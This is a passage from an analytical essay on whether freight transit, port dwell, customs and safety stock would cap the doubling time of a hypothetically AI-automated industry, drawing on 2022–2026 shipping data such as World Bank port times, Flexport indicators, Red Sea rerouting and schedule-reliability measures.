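# Freight transit times and the doubling time of industry

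## Freight delay and the doubling time of industry

Freight delay is the time goods spend between producer and user, including time spent waiting. For an ordinary manufacturer, it mostly adds the cost of financing goods in transit. For an industry that uses its own output to expand, it may also limit the speed of growth. A machine tool that spends a month at sea builds nothing during that month, and a month can be a large part of a fast-growing industry's doubling time.

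The question comes from a small and recent literature on what would happen to physical production if machines took over all the labour in it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation put out as a rough research note, describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes the case in plain language, and his longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), contains the calculations. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.)

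### An industry that builds more of itself

Machines already make other machines but not workers, and Binder takes this to be the main reason industry grows as slowly as it does, because there is little point in building another factory if nobody is available to staff it. By his account, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest is invested in replacing worn-out equipment. If AI could run robots and other machinery as competently as people do, labour would become one more manufactured good. An industry could then put most of its output into new mines, power stations, factories and robots, and use those to produce more of the same.

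Forethought has in mind a large collection of machines spread over many factories, "each producing parts for machines which produce parts for machines", rather than a single robot that copies itself. Because these machines can reproduce only as a group, parts have to be shipped from one factory to the next, and the group doubles more slowly than one would guess from a single robot. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks. But robots need steel, electricity and buildings, so the industry as a whole has doubled only when the steel mills and power stations have doubled too.

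The cargo would differ from today's. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, in the fastest-growing mix of sectors, construction would rise from 4.7% to 19.5% of output, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1% and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Binder warns against taking these shares too literally, since prices would shift a great deal along the way, but the cargo would still be mostly heavy goods.

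No fully automated industry exists. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the world made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, which Binder reads as an unstated forecast that full automation will not happen. The question here is how much freight would slow industrial growth if machines did take over the labour.

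### Growth rate, doubling time and replication cycle

The doubling time of an industry is the time its stock of productive capital (the machines, buildings and other equipment that make things) takes to double. The growth rate, g, is the continuous rate at which that stock grows, per year or per day. The replication cycle is the time from starting to build a set of productive machines until that set can start building the next.

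Suppose 100 machines take twelve months to build and install another 100. There are 200 machines after one year and 400 after two, so the replication cycle and the doubling time are both twelve months. Doubling time equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the continuous growth rate g, so g is about 0.69 per year. The rate is less than 1, even though the number of machines grows by 100% in a year, because growth compounds continuously and machines added in January are already helping to build more in February.

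If the 100 machines can instead build 300 others in the same twelve months, the replication cycle is unchanged but the stock quadruples. The doubling time is then six months, and g is 1.39 per year. A long cycle is compatible with a short doubling time if each set of machines is productive enough, and much of the disagreement over freight depends on this point.

If some essential parts for the slower machines spend a month on a ship, and the builders are idle until it docks, the cycle lengthens from twelve months to thirteen and g falls to 0.64 per year. The stock then grows about 1.9-fold in a year instead of doubling, which is a small loss. But if the machines were so fast that the cycle took only one month without freight, the same voyage would lengthen it to two. The stock would then double six times a year instead of twelve, growing 64-fold instead of 4,096-fold.

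Forethought and Binder each estimate that an automated industry using present technology would double in about a year, and Forethought thinks the doubling time could eventually fall to weeks or days. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that energy supply could double in weeks, but this is a bound on one sector, not a forecast for the whole economy. A month of shipping may therefore be a minor delay if industry doubles in a year, or the main constraint on its growth if it doubles in weeks.

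These writers measure different things. Forethought counts robots and other physical actuators (machines that move or shape things), while Binder tracks physical output and does not convert it into GDP. Denain and Rivière track how many robots of each kind the world makes per year, and the yearly output of one product can double very quickly from a small base. Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, while output of robotic arms, at about 570,000 a year, doubles roughly every eight years. Neither figure is the doubling time of an industry in the sense used here.

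### Transit, dwell, lead time and capacity

Economists who model this kind of growth care about the lag of each input, which is the time from committing the input to when it contributes to output. Freight is one part of the lag. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also includes the time it takes to make a good, to cure or process it at the plant, and to bring a new plant into operation. People often confuse four quantities, both within freight and between freight and these other delays, that respond to quite different remedies.

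In a hypothetical example, a factory orders a gearbox from an overseas supplier. The order waits 56 days in the supplier's queue, and the supplier then takes 21 days to make the gearbox. The gearbox travels 2 days by truck to the port, waits there in a container for 5 days, spends 30 days at sea, waits another 4 days at the port of arrival, and travels 2 more days by truck.

The gearbox's transit time, when it is moving between places, is 34 days. Its dwell time, when it is standing still at a port, border or terminal, is 9 days. The lead time, from order to delivery, is 120 days, and well over half of that is unrelated to freight. A ship twice as fast would save the buyer 15 days, while a supplier with no backlog would save 56.

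Long lead times are therefore poor evidence of long journeys. Power transformers are a good example. Buyers wait years for them, but Part 3 of Binder's series puts the fabrication itself at about three months, and treats the rest as the length of the queue. Binder leaves such backlogs out of his growth calculation. His reasoning is that a queue is a symptom of too little production capacity: if manufacturers built enough of it, the queue would go away and the three months would remain. (In a fast-growing industry the queues might well come back, but then the thing to measure is capacity.)

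The term "lead time" has more than one meaning. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* uses it for the entire span from planning a new AI model to deploying it, which includes negotiating for chips and having them delivered. The narrower sense, the time from order to receipt, is the useful one for freight.

Freight capacity is the amount a route can deliver in a given time, usually measured in tonnes per year. If a ship with 50,000 tonnes of ore arrives every week, the route delivers 2.6 million tonnes a year whether the voyage lasts ten days or forty. Counting return trips, the ten-day route needs about three ships and the forty-day route about twelve. Slow voyages tie up ships, so delay affects capacity, but a route can have long delays without a shortage of capacity, or the reverse.

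Denain and Rivière make the same distinction between delay and capacity for robot production. Building a new factory causes a delay of at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The capacity limit comes from precision reducers, the gear units between a robot's motors and its joints. Their present supply would cap output at about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if the factory were built sooner.

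### The argument that freight sets a floor

A floor on doubling time, as opposed to a mere drag on growth, is a doubling time that no improvement in the machines themselves could beat. The argument that freight sets one has four premises:

1. Each doubling of the industry needs goods from far away.
2. The journeys of those goods follow one another, tier after tier.
3. The next round of building cannot start until the goods arrive.
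4. Nobody can make the journeys much shorter.

If all of this is true, the doubling time cannot be shorter than the total time of the successive journeys. With three successive journeys of 40 days each, the doubling time would be at least 120 days, and the growth rate at most 2.1 per year, even if the factories worked instantly.

The first premise requires some input, perhaps an ore or a precision component, that has no nearby source and no acceptable substitute. Many goods that cross oceans today don't meet this requirement, because they are imported only to save some money and an industry that needed them sooner could pay more and buy nearby. The requirement would also have to hold through the tenth doubling, when the industry is about a thousand times larger and might be able to build the missing plant next door. A single shipment of starter equipment would not count, since it delays the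 start of growth without changing the rate. Whether a source counts as nearby depends on the doubling time, since a two-day drive matters little to an industry that doubles every year but considerably to one that doubles every week.

A tier is a level in a supply chain. Tier 1 supplies the final assembler, tier 2 supplies tier 1, and so on down to the mine. Copper might go from a mine to a refinery, then to a wire maker, a motor factory and finally a robot plant, and each journey has to end before the next can begin. The second premise holds only if the long journeys happen one after another like this. If a motor, a battery and a camera cross the ocean in the same month, the assembler waits for only one voyage. The goods that travel through the most tiers must also make up a decent share of the final cost, or the longest delays won't matter much. Part 4 of Binder's series designs a solar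 power system for rapid reproduction. Its materials pass through two or three transport steps between extraction and installation, so one extra day per step adds two or three days in all. Binder expects much longer supply chains for robots and chips.

The third premise is true only if the goods in transit and in the warehouse are too few to keep the builders busy. In an established trade, ships arrive all the time, and a factory works today with what left port a month ago. Waiting for deliveries sets a minimum length for the replication cycle, but the stock can double in less than a cycle. The 100 machines that built 300 others doubled in half a cycle. A minimum doubling time therefore also requires that one round of building never does much more than double the stock.

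Binder denies that assumption, at least for chips. In the comments under Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he wrote that "you can compensate for longer lead times by increasing sector production". The commenter he was answering was not persuaded, and thought everything depended on whether massive spending could make up for long lead times in such a complex sector.

The fourth premise requires that neither moving goods faster nor moving factories closer together would make journeys much shorter. Faster transport would have to be too expensive or unable to carry enough weight, and something would have to keep successive production steps far apart. Time spent at ports and borders would also have to be hard to reduce. What counts as "much shorter" again depends on the doubling time. Halving the three 40-day journeys would leave 60 days in transit, which hardly matters to an industry that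 doubles once a year but still rules out doubling every few weeks.

Binder is optimistic about freight delays. In Part 3 of his series, he assumes that AI management would cut shipping times by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the mode of transport. In Part 4, he expects that building factories side by side would reduce most delays between steps to less than a day, though some raw materials might still have to come a long way. These are assumptions about a future industry, and anyone who believes in a high floor on the doubling time must think they are wrong.

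## How long goods take from door to door

Real journeys take about as long as the 40 days assumed in the example above. In 2026, a container from a factory near Shanghai takes just under six weeks to reach a factory in Chicago, and more than eight weeks to reach one in western Germany. The Chicago container is moving for less than half of its journey time. These totals are estimates that combine measured times with assumptions about distance and speed, because the best measurements each cover only part of the journey.

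### What the measurements cover

The broadest measurement runs from port to port. The World Bank's Logistics Performance Index report, *Connecting to Compete 2023*, uses records of 2.5 million container movements between May and October 2022. On average, 44 days passed between a container's arrival at the port of export and its exit from the port of import, with a standard deviation of 10.5 days. Containers spent just over 60% of this time, or about 27 days, on ships and the other 17 days or so in ports, including any where they changed ships. The average excludes the haul to the first port and from the last, as well as bulk cargo such as ore and grain.

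The 44 days may be too high, because the supply chain crisis that followed the pandemic was only just ending in mid-2022 and ports were slower than usual. But it may also be too low. The records come from TradeLens, a document-sharing platform that covered about a fifth of world container shipping, and the World Bank warns that the companies using it probably had more efficient supply chains than most. It's hard to say which error is larger.

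The freight forwarder Flexport (2026), which arranges shipments for others, publishes a more current figure every week. Its Ocean Timeliness Indicator measures the time from when goods are ready at the Chinese factory to when the container leaves the destination port. This includes the haul to the port and any wait for a ship, but not the final haul to the customer. In the week to 10 August 2026, the figure was 37.6 days to the US West Coast, 66.1 days to the US East Coast and 57.6 days to North Europe.

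These figures are medians over two weeks of Flexport's own shipments, excluding its premium services, so they describe ordinary sea freight for one company's customers. They can change quickly. The East Coast figure was 59.5 days a week earlier and, according to Flexport (2026), 53.6 in late February. The West Coast and North Europe figures were steadier, at 34 and 57.9 days in February.

### From Shanghai to Chicago

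Suppose a factory a day's drive from the port of Shanghai makes motors for an assembly plant in Chicago. Shipping lines and terminals typically want containers in the port 48 hours before departure, according to the World Bank. If the ship sails once a week and the motors may be ready on any day, they also wait an average of three and a half days for the next sailing. Exporters with unreliable trucking or infrequent ships send their goods even earlier, because missing a ship delays the goods by another week or more.

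The ship may reach its berth late, which delays the containers waiting in port to be loaded. In early 2026, ships typically waited two to three days outside Shanghai and Ningbo, China's two largest ports, according to S&P Global (2026).

The voyage to Los Angeles is about 5,700 nautical miles. At 16 knots, a fairly typical speed for a container ship, it takes 15 days.

The motors travel on a single ship, but most containers change ships at least once. In the World Bank's data, 44% of containers went directly from the port of export to the port of import, 38% changed ships once, 12% changed twice and 6% changed three times or more. That is an average of 0.8 changes per container. At each change the container waits for another ship, and if that ship also sails weekly, the wait is again three or four days on average. Containers going to or from small countries and islands change ships most often,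 because few shipping lines serve those places directly.

Unloading is fairly quick. In June 2022, the median container ship spent 1.5 days in a US port and 0.8 days in a Chinese one, not counting time at anchor. Larger ships take longer, so the medians weighted by ship capacity were higher, at 1.9 days and 1 day. Containers stay in port much longer than the ships that brought them. The average import container spent 7 days in port in the United States and 10 in Germany, but only 3 in Singapore and India. The World Bank suggests that the crisis explains some of the gap, because containers in the slower countries were waiting for trucks, and that some emerging economies had also built newer ports and better information systems.

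The steps so far add up to 31 days: one on the road in China, three and a half waiting for the weekly ship, two for the port's deadline, two and a half for the berth, 15 at sea and seven in the port of Los Angeles. Flexport's August figure for the same stretch is 37.6 days. Loading and unloading the ship would account for about three days of the difference. A late booking, a slow ship or a stop at another port could account for the other three or four.

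Chicago is about 3,250 km from Los Angeles, or 37 hours of driving at 88 km/h. US rules allow a driver 11 hours of driving between rests, so a lone driver needs about three days. That brings the whole journey to about 41 days. A container bound for western Germany has a much shorter final haul, since the Ruhr is a few hours from Rotterdam, but its voyage is more than twice as long.

### Suez, the Red Sea and Hormuz

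The voyage to Europe is so long partly because container lines stopped using the Suez Canal in December 2023, after Yemen's Houthi movement began attacking ships in the Red Sea. From Shanghai to Rotterdam, the route round the Cape of Good Hope is about 3,400 nautical miles longer, which adds nine days at 16 knots. The detour adds more time for ships bound for the eastern Mediterranean, because they have to sail up the Atlantic coast of Africa and then back east past Gibraltar. A voyage to Piraeus in Greece takes about 17 days longer.

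Shipping lines are now returning to the Red Sea. The shipping analysts Alphaliner put the share of ship capacity between the Far East and Europe on services using the Red Sea at 63% in the month to 15 October 2026. The share was 70% for the Mediterranean and 58% for North Europe, according to Blueconomy's *Trasporto marittimo, il 63% della capacità Far East-Europa torna a Suez* (2026). MarineLink's *Suez Canal Container Ship Transits Rebound* (2026) reports a much lower figure from the shipping association BIMCO. Of the container capacity passing through the canal or around the Cape in the first two weeks of October, 36% went through the canal, compared with 80% before the attacks.

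Alphaliner's count includes all the ships assigned to a service that uses the Red Sea, even though some of these services use the canal in only one direction. BIMCO's count covers actual passages and isn't limited to trade between Europe and the Far East. For a container bound for Europe today, the Alphaliner figure is probably the better guide, though it may be too optimistic.

Estimates of when the return will be complete also differ. The consultancy Linerlytica forecasts a full-scale return by the first quarter of 2027, according to *Container lines announce Suez return for 16 services* (PortNews, 2026). The logistics company DHL expects the transition to take another six to twelve months from mid-November, and only if security doesn't get worse, according to *Suez Canal Return Won't Resolve Global Shipping Congestion, DHL Warns* (Schuler, 2026). Worsening security is a real risk. In September,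 *Container Shipping Returns to Suez Despite Rising Red Sea Risks* (gCaptain, 2026) described Houthi advances around Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea.

Ships can't avoid the Strait of Hormuz by taking a longer route, because it is the only way into the Persian Gulf by sea. The United States and Iran have been at war since 28 February 2026. Between 22 and 25 November, about 32 ships a day crossed the strait with US assistance, compared with total traffic of about 138 ships a day in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026). The first figure leaves out ships that crossed without assistance, so traffic fell somewhat less than these numbers suggest. Cargo for the Gulf can instead land at ports outside the strait, such as Fujairah or Sohar, and continue by truck. DHL reports that ships wait more than two weeks for a berth at some Gulf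 ports.

Containers from China to the United States or Europe don't pass through Hormuz. But for a factory that depends on Gulf suppliers, the closure is as much a loss of capacity as a delay, because ships can't deliver the same tonnage by taking a longer route.

The table combines Flexport's figures with sailing times for a ship that travels at 16 knots and never stops.

| Lane | Non-stop sailing | Factory to port exit in 2026 | Suez and Hormuz in autumn 2026 |
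|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai to Los Angeles | 15 days | 34 days in February, 37.6 in August | Uses neither |
| Shanghai to New York, via Panama | 28 days | 53.6 days in February, 66.1 in August | Uses neither |
| Shanghai to Rotterdam | 27 days via Suez, 36 via the Cape | 57.9 days in February, 57.6 in August | 58% of capacity on services using the Red Sea |
| Shanghai to Piraeus | 21 days via Suez, 38 via the Cape | No figure | 70% of Mediterranean capacity on services using the Red Sea |
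| Shanghai to Dubai | 15 days | No figure | Hormuz traffic far below normal, no detour by sea |

Flexport's August figure for North Europe dates from before most of the return to Suez. If only the route changed, the figure would fall from 57.6 days to about 49. But the reduction may take a while to appear, because ports have to cope with ships arriving on new schedules.

Rerouting has affected shipping well beyond these lanes. The average sea voyage was 9% longer than in 2018, according to *Trade is steady but average voyage length up 9% since 2018*, an article on the *Review of Maritime Transport 2025* by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Ships carry more than 80% of the world's merchandise trade (UNCTAD, 2025), so an industry that buys its inputs around the world can't easily avoid sea freight.

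### Bulk cargo, rail and trucks

A fast-growing industry would need a lot of steel and copper, and the raw materials for these travel in bulk carriers, which are slower than container ships. The times below are again distance divided by speed, and exclude loading, unloading and queues.

| Journey | Distance | Assumed speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron ore, Port Hedland (Australia) to Qingdao (China) | 3,600 nautical miles | 12 knots | 12.5 days |
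| Iron ore, Tubarão (Brazil) to Qingdao | 11,000 nautical miles | 12 knots | 38 days |
| Copper concentrate, Antofagasta (Chile) to Shanghai | 10,100 nautical miles | 12 knots | 35 days |
| Container by rail, Chongqing (China) to Duisburg (Germany) | 11,000 km | 800 km a day | 14 days |
| Container by rail, Los Angeles to Chicago | 3,500 km | 1,200 km a day | 3 days |
| Truck with one driver, Los Angeles to Chicago | 3,250 km | 88 km/h, 11 hours between rests | 3 days |
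| Truck that never stops, Los Angeles to Chicago | 3,250 km | 88 km/h | 1.5 days |

Bulk cargo avoids much of the waiting that containers face. A mining company or its customer usually charters a whole ship, which leaves when it is full instead of on a fixed day of the week. Conveyors load the ore directly from a stockpile, and customs handles one large, uniform cargo instead of thousands of different ones. Most of the door-to-door time is therefore spent at sea, and better organisation wouldn't shorten it much.

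Choosing a nearer supplier would shorten the journey. Chinese steel mills buy iron ore from both Australia and Brazil, and the Australian ore arrives about 25 days sooner. A mill that needed ore quickly could buy only from Australia, if Australian mines could supply enough. Copper's transit time is harder to reduce. Copper concentrate is a powder that is only about a quarter to a third copper, so smelting it in Chile would considerably reduce the tonnage shipped, but the metal would still have to make the same 35-day voyage.

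Trains between China and Europe take roughly half as long as ships, even when the Suez Canal is open. The track gauge changes where they enter the former Soviet network and again where they leave it, and cranes usually move the containers to another train each time. Rail is useful for urgent components, but a train carries far less than a ship, so rail couldn't replace the sea route for heavy goods.

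Distance is a poor guide to transit time on land where borders and transit rules cause delays. The World Bank tracked containers from seaports to landlocked countries and found that those bound for Nepal and Mali took more than a week to arrive after leaving port. Delays were much shorter in eastern and southern Africa. Containers bound for landlocked countries also spent longer in port than those bound for the neighbouring coastal country.

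### Customs and paperwork

When goods arrive from abroad, the importer has to declare what they are, where they come from and what they are worth. Customs checks the declaration, charges any duty and picks out some containers for inspection. Food, chemicals and some machinery may also need approval from other agencies. The container can leave once all this is finished and a truck has come to collect it.

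The World Bank records only a container's total time in port, so its data don't show how many days go on paperwork, inspection or waiting. Its examples suggest that the main cause of delay varies greatly by country. In Algeria, the longest wait is for banks to approve the payment under exchange controls, which has to happen before the importer can submit a declaration. In Tunisia, the main cause is slow container handling at the port. In some African ports, importers leave goods on the quay because the port charges less than a warehouse would. Faster work by customs officers would make little difference in any of these cases.

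Paperwork seems to deter trade more than the other border procedures. In *Revisiting Time as a Trade Barrier*, Oberhofer, Pfaffermayr and Sellner (2018) studied trade among 63 countries from 2006 to 2012, using World Bank estimates of the time it took to export and import. They used a structural gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the cost of trading, and the barriers each country faces with all its other partners. Because the model included actual tariffs, the economists could calculate the tariff that would reduce trade by as much as one more day of border procedures.

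Oberhofer and colleagues estimated that an extra day is equivalent to a tariff of 0.82 percentage points. When they separated the procedures, the time spent preparing documents accounted for the effect. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 1.64 that barely excludes zero. It is more believable because earlier studies using other methods gave similar results, putting the cost of a day between 0.4 and 2 percentage points. In one of these, Hummels and Schaur compared air and sea shipments to the United States and used what importers paid for speed to estimate that a day in transit was worth at least 0.6% of the value of the goods.

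Interest accounts for very little of this. At 8% a year, financing a shipment for one more day costs about 0.02% of its value. Oberhofer and colleagues mention other costs of delay: goods spoil or go out of date, and buyers who don't know when a shipment will arrive spend money protecting themselves. A tariff equivalent therefore measures how much a delay deters traders, not how much it would slow an industry's growth.

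Governments have already removed some of these delays. Between 2006 and 2012, the time to prepare documents fell by an average of 3.4 days for trade between low- and middle-income countries. According to the model, this directly raised their trade by 8%, as much as a tariff cut of 1.3 percentage points would have. That is less than 0.4 points per day, so the figure of 0.82 is only a rough guide. If these countries had cut their document times to the rich-country average, the direct gain would have been 20%. Both gains shrink by about half when the model includes the resulting changes in trade and incomes elsewhere.

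India made a much larger improvement at one port, Visakhapatnam on the east coast. The average container stay there fell from 32.4 days in 2015 to 5.3 days in 2019, after a public-private company began attaching radio tags to containers so that their owners could track them. The World Bank gives the tracking system much of the credit, but India was also investing in its ports and inland connections at the time, so it's unclear how much the tags would have achieved alone.

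Two other reforms deal with the paperwork directly. With pre-arrival processing, importers send their declarations while the goods are still at sea, and customs decides before the ship docks which containers to inspect. With a single window, a trader submits all the documents once, through one electronic system, instead of separately to customs, the port and each inspection agency. Neither the 3.4 days nor the improvement at Visakhapatnam measures the effect of these reforms alone.

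A voyage from China takes at least two weeks, which is plenty of time to process a customs declaration. If the paperwork is ready when the ship arrives, it adds no time to the journey of a container that customs doesn't inspect. The United States already requires details of sea cargo 24 hours before a ship loads it abroad, so paperwork is probably not the main reason containers spent a week in US ports. Customs has much less time to prepare for a truck that reaches the border two hours after leaving the factory.

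### Which days automation could remove

The journey from Shanghai to Chicago divides roughly into the stages below. The figure of seven days at the port of Los Angeles is especially approximate because it dates from 2022.

| Part of the journey | Type | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Driving to Shanghai, sailing to Los Angeles, driving to Chicago | Movement | 17.5 |
| Loading and unloading the ship | Handling | 3 |
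| Container's stay in Los Angeles | Administration, handling and waiting for a truck | 7 |
| Port's 48-hour deadline | Administration and handling | 2 |
| Wait for the weekly ship | Waiting | 3.5 |
| Ship's wait for a berth | Waiting | 2.5 |
| Truck driver's rest | Waiting | 1.5 |
| Unexplained | Unknown | 3.6 |
| Total | | 40.6 |

Driverless trucks would remove the day and a half of rest. Software could prepare and check the documents in minutes, and if automated cranes and trucks were available at all hours, there would be little reason for a container to stay in Los Angeles longer than the three days that were normal in Singapore and India in 2022. That would save four days. A port that tracked the exact location of each container could also accept it half a day before loading instead of two days, saving another day and a half. Together, these changes would shorten the journey from about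 41 days to 34.

The wait for the weekly ship is harder to automate away because it depends on the amount of cargo. Shipping lines sail weekly because they need a week to fill a large ship. A growing industry would ship more, and daily sailings on the same route would cut the average wait from three and a half days to half a day. Enough berths would end the wait outside Shanghai. With both improvements, the journey would take about 28 days, or 24 to 25 if the unexplained days also disappeared.

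Automation alone shortens this container's journey by a factor of 1.2, and all the improvements together shorten it by about 1.7, compared with Binder's range of 1.3 to 3. The World Bank's average of 44 days suggests a similar limit, since it would fall to about 27 days, a factor of 1.6, if containers spent no time in ports. The upper end of Binder's range is plausible for a truck that crosses a slow border, but not for a container ship that travels at today's speed over today's distances. Bulk cargo has even less to gain because it spends nearly all of its journey at sea.

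## Stock in transit and stock held against late arrival

A plant in Chicago can build every day even though its motors take about 41 days to come from Shanghai, because it installs the ones that left the factory about six weeks earlier. A longer journey would put more motors on the road and at sea, but the plant would still receive just as many each day.

### Little's law and growing demand

By Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, the average stock in a system equals the average flow through it multiplied by the average time each item spends inside. Goods in transit are called pipeline stock. A buyer who imports $1 billion of parts a year with 40 days in transit has a pipeline stock of $1 billion × 40/365, or about $110 million, and halving the transit time would halve it.

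The law holds whether ships sail daily or weekly, and even if some parts take longer than others, as long as the averages are steady, which they aren't in a growing industry. Today's arrivals left 40 days ago, while today's shipments have to meet demand 40 days from now. Today's shipments therefore have to be 2^(40/D) times today's arrivals, where D is the doubling time of demand in days. If demand doubles every year, the factor is 1.08, so the supplier ships 8% more than the plant receives. If demand doubles every 30 days, the factor is 2.5, and the pipeline holds about 66 days' worth of parts at the current rate of arrival, compared with 42 when demand doubles yearly.

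This weakens the third premise of the argument that freight sets a floor on doubling time, namely that the next round of building can't start until the goods arrive. On a route already in use, building never stops. But the supplier has to expand 40 days ahead of the plant, and this burden is greater the faster the industry grows. Freight therefore slows growth, possibly by a lot, without forcing a wait between rounds.

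The premise is still true of the first shipment on a new route, and of a new design that needs parts nobody has sent yet. It can also become true if growth is faster than the supplier expected. Suppose demand doubles every 30 days but the supplier planned for every 36. Arrivals will fall 14% short of what the plant needs, and no new order can correct that for 40 days. If demand doubled yearly, the same proportional error would leave a shortage of only 1.3%, which a small stock would cover for a long time.

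### The safety-stock formula

Safety stock is what a plant holds so that a late delivery or a rise in demand doesn't stop production. The standard formula is:

Safety stock = z × √(Lσ_d² + d²σ_L²)

Here d is the average demand per day and σ_d is its standard deviation, which measures how much demand varies from day to day. L is the average lead time in days and σ_L is its standard deviation. The multiplier z depends on the acceptable risk of a shortage. For a 95% chance of getting through each order cycle without one, z is 1.645.

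Suppose a plant uses 100 motors a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and waits 40 days for an order. If every order arrives on time, σ_L is zero and the safety stock is 1.645 × √(40 × 20²), or 208 motors, about two days of demand. If the arrival time has a standard deviation of six days, the safety stock rises to 1.645 × √(40 × 20² + 100² × 6²), or 1,009 motors. That is about ten days of demand, and nearly all of it protects against late ships.

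By Little's law, ten days of stock means a motor waits in the warehouse for an average of ten days. If the motors come once a week, the plant also uses up each delivery over the following week, which adds three and a half days on average. With a journey of 40 days, the total lag is more than 53 days, even when every ship is on time.

The formula is only approximate. It assumes that demand on different days is independent and that demand over the lead time follows a bell curve. Real delays usually have a long tail, so a plant that sets its stock by the formula will run out more often than predicted. On the other hand, the formula assumes that one late ship holds up all supplies. A large industry that receives a ship every day would go without only one day's parts if a ship broke down, so it could hold less stock against breakdowns. More frequent ships wouldn't help much against a typhoon or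 a port queue that delays them all.

### Why measures of punctuality disagree

Schedule reliability is the share of ships that arrive on time. For September 2026, the freight-data company Xeneta put it at 27% and the shipping analysts Sea-Intelligence at 50.6%, according to PortNews (2026).

Part of the gap comes from how late a ship can be and still count as on time. Xeneta allows 24 hours either side of the planned arrival. Sea-Intelligence allows one calendar day either side, according to Xeneta's *Schedule reliability*, a guide to a data service that uses Sea-Intelligence's method. Under the calendar-day rule, a ship due just after midnight on Tuesday could arrive late on Wednesday evening, almost 48 hours behind schedule, and still count as on time.

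The choice of schedule probably matters more. Shipping lines keep revising their arrival dates during a voyage. Xeneta ignores these revisions and uses the schedule the line published when it launched or last redesigned the service. The logistics company Kuehne+Nagel uses the date the line was giving 14 days before the ship arrived. If a line warns three weeks ahead that a ship will be ten days late, and the ship arrives exactly ten days late, Xeneta counts it as late but Kuehne+Nagel counts it as on time.

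Kuehne+Nagel's *seaexplorer Schedule Reliability Report* (2025) puts schedule reliability at 54.8% for September 2025. Sea-Intelligence's *Global schedule reliability plateaus around the 65% mark* (2025) gives 65.2% for the same month, and Ozuygur's *Europe - North America stands out against poor global reliability* (2025), which uses Xeneta's data, gives 36% for the third quarter. The shipping consultancy Drewry (2025) writes that older measures fix the arrival date only 15 days ahead. Drewry doesn't name these measures, but if Sea-Intelligence's is one of them, that would explain much of the gap between its figure and Xeneta's. It wouldn't explain why Sea-Intelligence's figure is also ten points above Kuehne+Nagel's, so the calendar-day rule and the choice of routes must matter too.

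The gap appears in other months too, though both companies' figures show that shipping became much less punctual between May and October 2026. In May, the most punctual month of the year in both companies' data, Xeneta (2026) counted 39% of ships as on time, while Sea-Intelligence's figure was 64.7%, according to PortNews' *Liner schedule reliability reaches 2026 high in May* (2026). By October, Xeneta's figure had fallen to 24%, its lowest since July 2022 (MundoMaritimo, 2026). Sea-Intelligence's had fallen to 46.6%, its lowest since September 2022 (MundoMaritimo, *Maersk lidera la confiabilidad de itinerarios entre las principales líneas navieras*, 2026).

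Xeneta's measure is more useful for a plant that ordered its parts six weeks ago, because the plant had only the original schedule to plan with. Drewry makes a similar case for its own measure, which fixes the arrival date up to six weeks ahead. Revised dates are better for booking next week's trucks.

### How late the ships are

The average delays also measure different things. Sea-Intelligence's September average of 6.65 days covers only late ships, while Xeneta's average of 6 days for the same month appears to cover all arrivals. In the first quarter of 2023, Sea-Intelligence's average was 5.23 days for late ships and 1.70 days for all ships, according to PortNews' *Schedule reliability increases to 58.3% in Q1 2023* (2023).

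Punctuality varied widely by route. Xeneta found that 4% of ships from the Far East to Europe were on time in September, and the average delay was 9.9 days. To North America, 20% were on time and the average delay was 6.9 days. Across the Atlantic, 53% of ships were on time in October, and the average delay was two days.

The safety-stock formula uses the spread of the delays, σ_L, and these headline figures give only a rough idea of it. If every ship came exactly six days late, buyers would order six days earlier and need no extra stock. On the route to North America, σ_L must be at least about three days, because a fifth of the ships were on time and the rest were late enough to bring the average to 6.9 days. The World Bank's standard deviation of 10.5 days for port-to-port journeys is probably too high for a single route, since it also includes the differences between routes. The σ_L of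 six days in the example above is a reasonable value between the two, but nobody has measured σ_L for this journey.

Cargo can also be late without any ship being late. Xeneta leaves cancelled sailings out of its reliability figure, but containers booked on a cancelled sailing still have to wait for another ship. In October, shipping lines withdrew 18% of planned capacity between the Far East and Europe, up from 6% in September. The *Schedule Reliability Scorecard* (2024) from eeSea, which now supplies Xeneta's reliability data, shows that a ship four weeks behind can take over the slot of a later sailing. The ship is then officially back on schedule, and the delay appears as four lost sailings instead.

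A plant can hold less stock against late arrival if it chooses its shipping line and port carefully. In September, Sea-Intelligence counted 64.8% of Maersk's ships as on time but only 26.7% of Wan Hai's. The port matters because delays build up along a route. On one trans-Pacific service described by eeSea, most ships were almost four days late when they reached the US West Coast. At later ports, delays of more than 20 days were not unusual, and they varied more. A plant supplied through the first port could hold a much smaller buffer than one supplied through the last.

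### Days in the warehouse

Goods often stand still for longer than they travel. US manufacturers in 2025 held inventories worth roughly 47 days of shipments, according to the Census Bureau's monthly survey. That is slightly longer than the whole journey from Shanghai to Chicago, and every manufacturer in a supply chain holds its own stock.

Very roughly, a third of this stock is materials, a third is unfinished goods and a third is finished goods awaiting sale. The materials alone amount to about 16 days. Since most materials come from within the country and travel for only a few days, they spend more time in the storeroom than on the road. For a part that crosses the Pacific, the reverse is true. (The survey can't separate the two kinds of stock perfectly, because a company's inventory may include goods that it already owns but that are still at sea.)

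Not all of this stock is due to freight. Some of the unfinished goods are on a machine or curing, and companies also buy in bulk for a discount or build up stock before a busy season. Customs records from Peru give a better idea of how much time importers set aside for delays. Carballo, Graziano and colleagues (2017), in *Border Processing, Trade Costs and New Trade Policy*, used data on individual shipments from 2007 to 2013 to separate the time that port workers and officials needed from the time that goods were just in storage.

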